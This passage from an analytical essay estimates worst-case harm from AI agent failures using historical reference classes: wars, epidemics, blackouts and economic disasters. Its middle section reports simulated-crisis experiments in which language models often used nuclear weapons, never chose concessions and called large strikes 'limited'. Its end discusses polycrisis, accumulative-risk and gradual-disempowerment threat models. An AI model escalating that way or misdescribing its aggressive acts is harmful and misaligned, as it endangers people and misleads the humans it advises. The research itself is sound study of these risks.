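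This scenario contains both of Fearon's obstacles. A state can't prove how good its cyberweapons are without helping the other side fix the holes they use, and Japan had the same difficulty in 1904. Either state could switch off its own agents, but the first to do so would be exposed, so they would have to trust each other, as in disarmament. Inspecting an agent's code would be of limited help, because it is hard to predict a language model's behaviour from its inner workings, and the owner can change the agent's instructions afterwards.

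A spiral of cyberattacks would become a war only if leaders decided to use armed force, and states have broken into each other's computers for decades without starting a war over it. Agents could shorten the time available for that decision. In 1914, diplomats had 37 days between the assassination and Britain's entry into the war, and they still ran out of time. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, which an automatic response would not have allowed him to do.

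### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear war. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Several newer experiments help show what drives the escalation.

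The simplest example is a game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The agents are told how the outcomes rank, from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model or a Gemini model.

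| Version of the game | Games that ended in war, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 52 (65%) |
| Three agents | 65 (81%) |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 80 (100%) |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 34 (42.5%) |

Agents who know the game ends after the tenth round have no reason to hold back in that round. That removes the reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. In the basic version of the game, nearly every war began in the first round, so the agents weren't reacting to anything the other had done. They attacked because they expected an attack, or because they wanted the best outcome.

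The percentages are weak evidence of how often real rivals would fight, since the rules made a surprise attack the best possible result and allowed no retaliation. The differences between the versions are more useful. Messages reduced war even though they weren't binding, which is somewhat more hopeful than Fearon's account of cheap talk between states. Adding a third agent increased war, which is a concern for agent ecosystems because they have many more than three.

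*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated a much more detailed crisis. It ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between two nuclear-armed powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a leader's action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

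Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Someone who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

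However, the set-up probably encouraged escalation. Claude wrote during one game that its instructions described an opportunity that might not come again. Every game also produced a winner, which a real nuclear war might not. No humans played, so the experiment can't show whether people given the same instructions would have been more restrained.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with American business students who had used the same briefings and lists of actions in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first, so escalation in an exercise isn't unique to AI. In the first round, the models matched the students' choice 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, this fell to between 16% and 33%, so a model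 that resembles people at the start of a crisis may not do so later. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, but Payne's experiment suggests that a peaceful explanation can accompany a very aggressive move. There, GPT-5.2 described one large nuclear strike as controlled and strictly limited.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked the models to recommend one of five responses, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but recommended using them in less than 2%.

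Part of the gap between this and Payne's results arises because a small rate per decision adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would do so at least once in about 27% of games of that length. The actual rates were two to three times higher. The rest of the gap could come from facing an opponent who also escalates, or from the way Payne described the crises, but no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

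The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five attempts produced the same advice for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts but not on others. Advice also depended on the country being advised. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real military doctrines, as Jensen and colleagues point out.

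The usual objection to all these experiments is that nobody dies in a simulated crisis, and that a model trained on many thrillers and books on strategy may just continue the story the prompt suggests. Real leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using the weapons. This is a strong reason not to treat 86%, or even 2%, as a forecast.

The objection has less force for AI than for people, though. A general knows when a wargame is not real, but a model receives a written description in either case and may have no reliable way to tell an exercise from a real crisis. Behaviour in exercises is therefore relevant if governments use similar models for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions, so a model is most likely to influence one through advice.

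### What wars have cost

| War | Deaths, including civilians | Share of world population | Battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 15–22 million | 0.8–1.2% | About 8.6 million |
| Second World War | 48.5–85 million | 2.1–3.7% | About 16.6 million |

*The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, by Cirillo and Taleb, gives the range for all deaths in the Second World War. Its width shows how uncertain even fairly recent death tolls are. World averages also hide how much losses varied between countries. Poland lost about a sixth of its people, while some countries lost hardly any.

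Most wars are far smaller than the Second World War. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war had 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War had about 2,100 times as many.

For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset and colleagues fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53, which describes how common wars of roughly a given size are. The exponent for wars above a given size is lower by 1, at about 0.53, slightly below Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62 for epidemics. Wars above a given size therefore become only about 3.4 times rarer when that size rises tenfold. At this rate, one would expect 0.8 wars at least as large as the Second World War among the 51 that the curve covers, so an analyst could not leave it out of the class as a freak event.

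A war can become large by starting violently, lasting a long time or intensifying. To compare these explanations, Clauset and colleagues took yearly death tolls for wars since 1946 and divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. In each further year of war, deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and about a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Decreases were about as likely as increases.

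Even so, occasional increases account for most of the deaths. A war that kills 10,000 people a year for four years kills 40,000. If the annual toll doubles every year, the total is 150,000, and if it rises tenfold after the first year and stays there, the total is 310,000.

Civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths a year tended to de-escalate, perhaps because the two sides ran short of recruits or money. Large wars between states showed no such tendency. States can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies, so even a very large war can keep growing.

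When Clauset and colleagues simulated wars between states without escalation, they got too few large ones. When they added escalation, the simulated sizes were close to the real ones. The evidence is weaker for these wars than for civil wars, because the yearly data include changes from only 18 wars that involved fighting across borders. For the simulation, the researchers borrowed escalation factors from civil wars and multiplied the first-year death tolls by 20. The simulation shows only that escalation could explain the largest wars.

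The version that matched best allowed fighting to escalate twice a year instead of once. If that is right, the size of a conflict depends partly on how many rounds of escalation happen before it ends. AI agents could go through hundreds before a person noticed. Each round still requires some means of doing more harm, so two pricing programs can escalate indefinitely without hurting anyone, while agents with access to power stations or weapons could do serious damage within a few rounds.

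### Whether large wars have become rarer

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined, including war between major powers. His explanations include trade, democracy and changes in moral attitudes. If the decline is real, the world wars may be poor guides to what could happen now.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether the decades after 1945 were unusually peaceful. Large wars, those with more than 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, and about every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as long and peaceful. If large wars continued at the post-war rate, it would take about another hundred years to show convincingly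 that the risk had fallen.

Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years, with civilian deaths included. The average gap between conflicts that killed at least 20 million people was 252 years, so several decades without one are no evidence of a change. They also object that Pinker makes the distant past look more violent by treating the Mongol invasions as one event, although the invasions lasted more than a century and historians divide them into at least a dozen conflicts.

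The two sides also measure different things. Pinker divides war deaths by the world's population, which is useful for estimating how much danger an average person was in. Clauset objects that this assumes wars grow with the world's population, as if more people in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. Absolute death counts seem the better guide to how many people a future war might kill.

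Large wars are so rare that the tests used by Clauset and by Cirillo and Taleb would miss anything but a dramatic change in the risk, so they don't show that it stayed the same. In 2020, Céline Cunen and two colleagues analysed wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and found that wars had probably become less deadly from about 1950. A modest decline therefore seems quite likely, but there is no good evidence that a war on the scale of the Second World War has become impossible.

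A decline would lower the odds of such a war but not the implied bound, which depends only on the worst case in the class. The odds matter more for estimating how much harm AI agents might add. Clauset estimates that, if the risk has not changed, a war at least as large as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years. If AI agents made such wars 10% more frequent, they would add at least 10,000 battle deaths a year on average, even though nearly every year would pass without such a war.

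## How far the implied limit moves with the class chosen

Someone who expects the worst failure among AI agents to resemble the worst blackout would plan for a few hundred deaths, while someone who expects it to resemble the worst epidemic would plan for the death of a third of humanity. The table below gives the worst case from each class. Computer worms are listed separately from diseases because they are more like a software failure.

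| Class and worst case | Killed, of those affected | Killed, of the world | Largest fall in yearly output | Duration | Recovery | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crises: Great Depression | No reliable count | No reliable count | 29% in the US, 37% in Uruguay | Four years of decline in the US | US output back at its 1929 level in 1936 | 0.77 |
| Power-grid cascades: North America, 2003 | About 11 in a million | About 1 in 11 million | Less than 0.1% in the US | Up to four days | Nearly complete within days | 0.82–1.31 |
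| Epidemics: Black Death | A third or more of Europeans | About 35% (range 19–51%) | Unknown | About two decades | Over a century for Europe's population | 0.34–1.05 |
| Computer worms: NotPetya | Few if any | Few if any | About 0.01% of world output | Weeks | Nearly complete | No estimate |
| Ecological collapses: China's sparrows | About 0.3% of Chinese people | About 0.07% | Nearly 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, in a World Bank scenario | About three years | Harvests within years, extinct species never | No estimate |
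| Wars: Second World War | About a sixth of Poles | 2.1–3.7% | 74% in Germany | Six years | German output back at its pre-war level in the 1950s | 0.53–0.67 |

The output figures for the Depression and the war come from *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008), which compares output per person in the peak year before a crisis with the lowest year during it. The blackout's death toll is an estimate that applies New York City's death rate to the whole affected area.

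The exponent for financial crises has the weakest support of any in the table. *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026) measures waves of stress in the region's government bonds and gives an exponent of 1.77, which becomes 0.77 after the same conversion as for wars. Only 40 waves were large enough to use, and a log-normal curve fits them slightly better than a power law.

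For deaths, the highest bound is about four million times the lowest, a spread of 6.6 powers of ten. Leaving out the Black Death would barely change this, since by Cirillo and Taleb's figures the Plague of Justinian killed about 29% of humanity in the sixth century. Counting only events since 1900 narrows the spread more, to about 5.5 powers of ten, because the worst cases are then the 1918 flu and the Second World War, which each killed roughly 3% of humanity.

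The implied limit on lost output varies by a factor of about 1,000. The 2003 blackout cost the United States 0.03–0.09% of a year's output, while Germany's output had fallen by 74% by 1946. The range is narrower than for deaths mainly because a blackout costs money even when nobody dies.

These spreads also depend on whether one counts deaths or the share of the population killed. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people. According to Cirillo and Taleb, the same share of today's population would be about 2.7 billion, which raises the bound twentyfold. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, questions this kind of scaling for epidemics, as Clauset does for wars, because it's unclear why a plague in ancient Athens should be scaled by the world's population instead of Greece's.

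The bound for wars rises a lot when the data go further back. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers conflicts since the year 1. The worst case in its data is the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century, which killed about 38 million people, or 19% of the world's population. That is about six times the share that died in the Second World War.

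Such figures are doubtful. The Three Kingdoms toll covers 60 years of fighting that historians group under one name. Death tolls for ancient China can also depend on tax records. The An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century supposedly killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb say the real number could be a tenth of that, because a fall in the number of tax collectors may explain part of the apparent drop in population. An analyst therefore has to choose between a short list of reliable cases and a longer one whose highest toll may be wrong.

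### Why the worst case so far is not a limit

Suppose n events have happened, the events are independent, and the process behind them doesn't change. The largest of the first 2n events is then equally likely to come in the first half or the second, so there is a 50% chance that the next n events will include a new record, whatever the distribution of sizes.

The tail exponent determines how far the record is likely to move. If the chance of a loss above x is C·x^(−a), then among n events one expects nC·x^(−a) losses above x. The typical record is roughly the x at which this number equals 1, which is

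x = (nC)^(1/a).

Doubling the number of events therefore multiplies the typical record by 2^(1/a).

The exponent varies with the data as well as the kind of event. For epidemics, estimates from historical death tolls are well below 1, but *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an exponent of about 1.05 for 168 epidemics since 1960 that killed more than 300 people.

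| Record | Tail exponent | Growth of the typical record when events double |
|---|---|---|
| US blackouts, 2002–2018 | 1.31 | 1.7 times |
| Epidemics, 1960–2015 | 1.05 | 1.9 times |
| North American blackouts, 1984–2006 | 0.82 | 2.3 times |
| Epidemics since 429 BC, Cirillo and Taleb's fit | 0.62 | 3.1 times |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | 3.7 times |
| Epidemics since 429 BC, Corral's fit | 0.344 | 7.5 times |

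For wars, a factor of 3.7 would raise the record from 16.6 million battle deaths to about 61 million. This would take a while, since the list contains 95 wars between states and a new one has begun about every two years. But the record could be broken much sooner, since Clauset's estimate implies a 43% chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War in any given century.

Records also grow quickly if the sizes are log-normal. Under the log-normal curve Corral fitted to epidemics, the typical record for 72 epidemics is about 120 million deaths, close to the Black Death's toll. Doubling the number of epidemics to 144 raises it to about 300 million. The dispute over which curve is right therefore affects how fast the record grows, but not the conclusion that the record is a poor limit.

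The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how far a new record can exceed earlier ones. They killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next-largest attack in a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) removed the attacks from the data and fitted several curves to the rest. The curves implied an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that large during those 40 years. The result was similar when they used only data up to 1998, so an analyst could have known before 2001 that an attack on this scale was fairly likely.

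Corral has a similar example, from when COVID-19 had killed about a million people. One can estimate its final toll as the average toll of all epidemics that killed at least a million. That average is 21 million for the 18 recorded cases, 109 million under the log-normal curve, and infinite under a power law with an exponent below 1. Corral calls this a mathematical exercise and not a forecast, but it shows that the choice of curve can matter more than the data.

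Data can sometimes reveal a real limit. Engineers who design for floods and storms estimate a return level, the size that an event should exceed about once in T years. Using the formula in *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils*, the return level for large T is approximately

μ + (σ/ξ)(T^ξ − 1).

Here μ and σ set the typical size and spread, and ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, it equals 1/a, and the return level rises without limit as T grows. If ξ is negative, T^ξ shrinks towards zero, and the return level approaches a maximum of μ − σ/ξ.

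Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ at about 1.5 for wars and 1.6 for epidemics, so neither record shows any sign of an upper limit. Corral warns that one popular method of estimating ξ can give only positive values and would therefore miss a limit even if there were one. However, Cirillo and Taleb's main estimates use a curve that also allows negative values. Even the imprecise estimate for epidemics is about three standard errors above zero.

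### Losses that cannot exceed the whole population

The only certain limit is that no event can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb use the same method for wars as for epidemics, stretching the scale on which they measure deaths so that the power law doesn't give an infinite average. Let L be the smallest toll they count and H the population of the world. They replace each toll Y with

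φ(Y) = L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation hardly changes a small toll. With H at 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million. Larger tolls stretch increasingly. The death of half of humanity becomes 5 billion, the death of 99% becomes 33 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinite. Because the stretched tolls have no upper limit, they could follow a power law. Cirillo and Taleb fit one, convert it back to real deaths and calculate what they call the shadow mean.

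For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. Across the thresholds tested, the shadow mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average. The shadow mean isn't very sensitive to the exact maximum, H, since setting H to 9 billion raises it only to 40.4 million.

Corral objects that the stretching makes practically no difference to the fit, since even the largest epidemic in the data moves only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. The data therefore can't show how the curve bends near the whole population, yet the average depends on that part of the curve. This objection seems right, and it means that 36.9 million is much less certain than it looks. The direction of the correction is more believable, because when rare events cause most of the harm, a short record will usually contain too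 few of them, and its average will usually be too low.

The method gives a finite average, but its only upper bound is the death of everyone, so it doesn't help show that the harm from AI agents would be limited.

Output has a similar ceiling, because a country can't lose more than all of it. In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa, 2011), the authors deal with this by looking at the ratio of normal output to output in the disaster. If b is the share of output lost, the ratio is

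z = 1/(1 − b).

Here z is the level before a loss divided by the level after it. A loss of half gives a z of 2, and Germany's 74% loss gives about 3.8. As the loss approaches 100%, z goes to infinity. Barro and Ursúa report a tail exponent of 3.5 for z, so doubling the number of disasters multiplies the typical largest z by only 1.22. That increase would raise the worst loss from Germany's 74% to about 79%.

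The bound on a country's loss of output therefore varies much less with the class chosen than the bound on deaths does. This is hardly reassuring, because it varies less as a result of some countries having already come fairly close to losing all their output.

### Pooling all kinds of catastrophe

An analyst who can't choose between classes might combine them all. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt merged Wikipedia's lists of large disasters and kept every event that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when it began. The 85 events were 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Technological disasters are missing because their death tolls were much smaller.

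Seventeen events killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. An analyst who considered only wars and epidemics would miss nearly half of them.

Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, or about one every 50 years. Steinhardt finds that catastrophes become about ten times rarer when the share killed rises tenfold (a tail exponent of 1). By this rule, a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity should occur about once in 500 years, so there is a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. The rule fits smaller events less well. It predicts two per decade that kill at least 0.1%, but the record contains slightly less than one per decade.

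Eleven is a small number to base a rate on. If such catastrophes happen at random, the true rate could easily be half of Steinhardt's estimate or nearly twice as high, even if the list is complete.

Pooling also hides that many catastrophes belong to several classes. The Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China appears twice on Steinhardt's list, as a war and as a famine. Disease caused most of the deaths that followed the European conquest of the Americas. The Black Death struck a Europe already weakened by hunger. The worst case in one class may therefore owe much of its size to the mechanism of another, and a comparison with AI agents based on only one mechanism would miss this.

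Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. This addition is a personal judgement and doesn't come from the list. It is based on features that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe, such as the ability to copy itself, as pathogens do, and perhaps to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. Two-thirds of the 15% total therefore comes from an argument about mechanisms, and one-third from the historical rate.

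Steinhardt also examines the extinction of other species, where the worst case is by definition the death of every member. Fossils suggest that a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any year, though the rate has varied a lot. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34% of mammals went extinct, compared with the roughly 4% normally expected.

Steinhardt uses extinctions mostly to learn about causes. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because they starve when the prey becomes scarce. Humans were an exception because they could live on other food while they hunted a species to extinction. Similarly, a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect, unless it can also live in another species.

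Adding species extinctions to a class that contains only human catastrophes raises the implied bound from about a third of the population to all of it, but the estimated odds of a disaster may stay the same or even fall. The bound doesn't reflect this difference because an outcome that happens once in a million years affects it the same way as one that happens every century.

### Economic disasters

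Barro and Ursúa's record is the closest equivalent for output. The 2011 version covers 40 countries from 1870 to 2006 and contains 183 falls in output per person of about 10% or more. The average fall was 21% and took 3.6 years to reach its lowest point.

| Period | Number of falls in output | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 51 | 17% |
| First World War | 31 | 21% |
| Early 1920s, possibly due to influenza | 8 | 22% |
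| Great Depression | 23 | 20% |
| Second World War | 25 | 37% |
| After the Second World War | 35 | 17% |
| Other | 10 | 15% |

The average disaster was fairly similar in most periods, but the worst cases varied. The largest fall in output was Germany's 74%, followed by 66% in Greece and Taiwan, all linked to the Second World War. Excluding wars, the largest was Russia's 48% in the 1990s, after the Soviet economy broke down. For the United States alone, the largest was 29%. Someone estimating how much output a country could lose in a failure among AI agents could therefore reasonably start from 29%, 48% or 74%.

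Barro and Ursúa argue against relying on American history, because the United States was unusually lucky in both world wars. That seems right for estimating the risk of economic disasters in general. But their argument doesn't show that wars belong in the class used for AI agents, since an agent failure that leaves factories and railways intact would be unlikely to reduce output by 74%.

Their own research shows how much this choice can matter. They use the disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe government debt, on the theory that investors want compensation for the risk of a collapse. Their model fits the historical returns reasonably well only when the sample includes wars.

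The results also depend on whether one measures output or consumption. British output rose during both world wars while consumption fell by 17%, because factories made weapons instead of goods for households. American output fell by 16% after the Second World War, so a list of disasters based on output includes the return to peace, even though consumption didn't fall. A measure of AI agents' output, such as the number of tasks they complete, could likewise rise during a failure that made people worse off.

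None of these figures include what happened afterwards. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) used data from 24 countries and found that roughly half of the drop in consumption was later reversed. An earlier version of the paper put the average drop at about 30%, which would leave a lasting loss of around 15%. The drop to the lowest point is therefore about twice the permanent loss, but counting only the permanent loss would ignore years of hardship.

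### Cases that people chose because they were severe

A list of famous crises leaves out the failures that had no serious consequences. Suppose a certain kind of failure has happened 10,000 times. It killed nobody in 9,990 cases and 100,000 people in each of the other ten. Someone who has heard of only those ten would expect the next failure to kill 100,000 people, but the average over all 10,000 is 100 deaths.

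The implied bound is 100,000 either way, since leaving out mild cases doesn't change the worst one, though it does distort the odds and the average. This is especially likely when the class is defined by a word like "crisis" or "collapse", which people apply only after a failure has become large.

Historical records can have enormous gaps. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* uses a database of 523 epidemics that killed more than 50 people between 1900 and 2015, but only 16 of them date from before 1960. Epidemics surely didn't become 30 times more common, so the database must be missing most of the earlier ones.

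The list of 72 historical epidemics has the same problem. Corral notes that it contains only one event between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. In one old history of epidemics in Spain, Corral found ten that killed more than 10,000 people and were not on the list. Cirillo and Taleb left out events at random, but that can't correct for a list that was already missing mostly small ones.

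Steinhardt's list also shows the bias in the rate of catastrophes, which appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. The jumps appear in every category, including famines, which should have become rarer as farming and storage improved. Better records are the most likely explanation for most of the increase.

Restricting the list to a period with better records doesn't necessarily help establish a bound. When Corral kept only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, the tail exponent barely changed, from 0.344 to 0.325, but the largest toll fell from 138 million to 59 million because the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian were excluded. A past class's exponent may therefore be more dependable than its worst case, although including many small epidemics changes the exponent too.

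Economic data have the opposite bias, because governments often stop collecting statistics when things are at their worst. Malaysia and Singapore have no output figures for much of the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa leave such countries out, since including their good years without their worst ones would make disasters look too rare. But this also removes some of the worst cases. When Barro and Ursúa later added China, Russia and Turkey, the new data included falls of 50%, 62% and 45%.

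Records of failures among AI agents could have both problems. Companies have little reason to publish small failures, so the public will hear mostly about large ones. A very large failure might also destroy the logs that investigators would need to measure it.

### Giving each class a weight

Instead of choosing one class, an analyst can give each class a weight that reflects how likely the new failure is to resemble it. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose there are two classes:

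- In the mild class, the worst case kills one person in a million.
- In the severe class, the worst case kills one person in ten.

An analyst is 99% confident that a failure among AI agents would resemble the mild class and gives the severe class the remaining 1%. The average share of people killed is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The severe class accounts for 99.9% of this. In a world of 8 billion people, the average is about 8 million deaths, although the analyst is 99% sure that the toll would be no more than about 8,000.

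Better information about the mild class would barely change the average. If its worst case were ten times deadlier, the average would rise by less than 1%, whereas raising the weight of the severe class from 1% to 2% would double it. The two classes contribute equally only when the severe class has a weight of about 1 in 100,000, and hardly anyone can judge similarity that precisely.

The result also depends on the kind of average. The geometric mean of the two classes, with the same weights, is about 1.1 in a million, almost exactly the mild class's figure. The arithmetic mean is the right one for expected deaths, since a 1% chance of 800 million deaths equals 8 million expected deaths. But a reader who sees only "one in a thousand" would probably imagine an outcome that neither class implies.

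Anyone can produce a frightening number by proposing a terrible reference class and demanding a 1% weight for it. This is a good reason to ask for evidence that the severe class shares the causal steps that produce the harm. It is a weaker reason to set the weight to zero, which would require near certainty that those steps can't occur. The average also overstates the harm of a typical failure, because the calculation uses the worst case of each class as its prediction, and most failures in either class would be much smaller.

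Clauset and Woodard faced a similar decision when their curves gave different odds for a large terrorist attack. They reported each result separately, because averaging can hide uncertainty about the tail's shape and make an estimate look too precise. For AI agents, too, it seems better to report the result for each class alongside the weights, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

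### Taking reach from one class and severity from another

So far, the example treats each class as a package, but a failure among AI agents could spread like one precedent and do harm like another. Suppose that the mild class reaches 10% of humanity and kills 1 in 100,000 of the people it reaches, while the severe class reaches 50% and kills 1 in 5. (These figures are also invented, and they give the same totals as before.) There are now four possible outcomes:

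| | Severity from the mild class | Severity from the severe class |
|---|---|---|
| Reach from the mild class | 1 person in 1,000,000 dies | 1 in 50 dies |
| Reach from the severe class | 1 in 200,000 dies | 1 in 10 dies |

The larger reach multiplies the deaths by 5, and the greater severity multiplies them by 20,000. Someone who thinks harmful content would spread among agents as widely as a disease, but harm each person no more than a blackout does, should therefore expect a death toll much closer to that of the mild class.

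If the analyst is certain about the larger reach and gives the greater severity a weight of 1%, the average is again about one death per thousand people. If evidence about what agents control reduced that weight to 0.01%, the average would fall to about one death per 67,000. With these figures, learning about severity is far more useful than learning about reach, although most experiments on content that spreads between agents measure reach.

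Real cases can be combined in the same way. The 2009 swine flu reached about a billion people. If a failure with that reach were as deadly as the 2003 blackout was in New York City, it would kill about 11,000. The blackout reached 50 million people. If a failure with that reach were as deadly as the Second World War was in Poland, it would kill about 8 million. The second toll is more than 700 times the first, though the failure reaches only a twentieth as many people.

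Multiplying like this assumes that reach and severity don't affect each other. But providers would probably switch agents off if a fault made them do obvious damage, before it had reached many people, while a fault that did slight damage could go unnoticed for years, as the loss of India's vultures did. Multiplying the greatest reach by the greatest severity would then overstate the harm. It could also understate the harm, because people in a disaster depend on outside help. New York's hospitals could bring in fuel and equipment from places that still had power, but a failure that reached everywhere at once would leave no such places.

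## Arguments that no past class sets a limit

Failures among AI agents could be worse than any past class suggests. Several kinds of crisis could happen together, leaving less outside help for each. Harm could also build up slowly, without a crisis. Finally, past crises may have stayed limited because people eventually tired, adapted or stepped in, and agents may remove those limits.

### Several crises at once

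*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines the danger of a polycrisis, a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Bales argues that the many harms AI could cause, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, could make each other much worse and end in extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bales aims to show only that this is plausible enough to study.

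Its main mechanism is that some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with others. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, for example, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. Repeated disasters can also wear people out, and inequality can shield the people with the most power to act. A public hospital's closure matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.

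Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 100 emergency patients a day, and each of two crises produces 60 a day. Everyone gets treated if the crises happen in different years, but 20 patients a day go untreated if they happen together. Adding up the untreated patients from each crisis alone would give zero, so the worst case of each would not predict the harm from both at once.

Common exposure could make such coincidences more frequent. Suppose that banks, hospitals and food suppliers each have a serious failure in 1% of months. If the failures are independent, all three happen together about once in a million months. If a tenth of each sector's failures come from a shared AI model that fails in all three sectors at once, all three happen together at least once in a thousand months, or about every 83 years.

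The best reply is that past crises also combined causes, so the record already includes the effects of such combinations. The 1918 flu spread through crowded army camps and troopships. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people after Japan's conquest of Burma cut off rice imports, a cyclone and a crop disease damaged the harvest, and wartime inflation made food unaffordable. The death toll of the Second World War includes deaths from famine and disease. Raising the bound for wars to allow for these interactions therefore partly counts them twice.

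This reply is convincing for wars and epidemics but much less so for blackouts and computer worms, which have mostly struck societies where nearly everything else was working. The WannaCry worm cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million in 2017, and a similar attack at the height of the pandemic could have done far more damage. The argument from combination therefore most weakens the lowest bounds, which are also the most reassuring.

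Crises can also weaken each other. A blackout would switch off many of the computers spreading a worm, and Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Bales leaves such effects aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong. The paper gives good reason to distrust a low bound but doesn't provide a way to calculate a higher one.

### Harm without a crisis

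Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative one, smaller harms wear down society's resilience until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers use networks of household devices to disrupt power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs.

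This is closer to the past classes than it first appears, because the story still leads to a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the spread of that collapse to trading errors that set off automated responses and to power station failures that cascade through a grid. The slow build-up beforehand resembles the way grids may drift towards their limits. The collapse could still be far worse than the worst past blackout, even though the mechanism would be familiar.

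In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without any collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, administration and defence. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to act on what people want. This would be an emergent failure, because it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

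Competition would drive the process, since a firm that kept people in charge might lose business to faster rivals. Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

The measures used for past crises could miss this kind of harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that output might grow quickly while people lose influence over what the economy produces.

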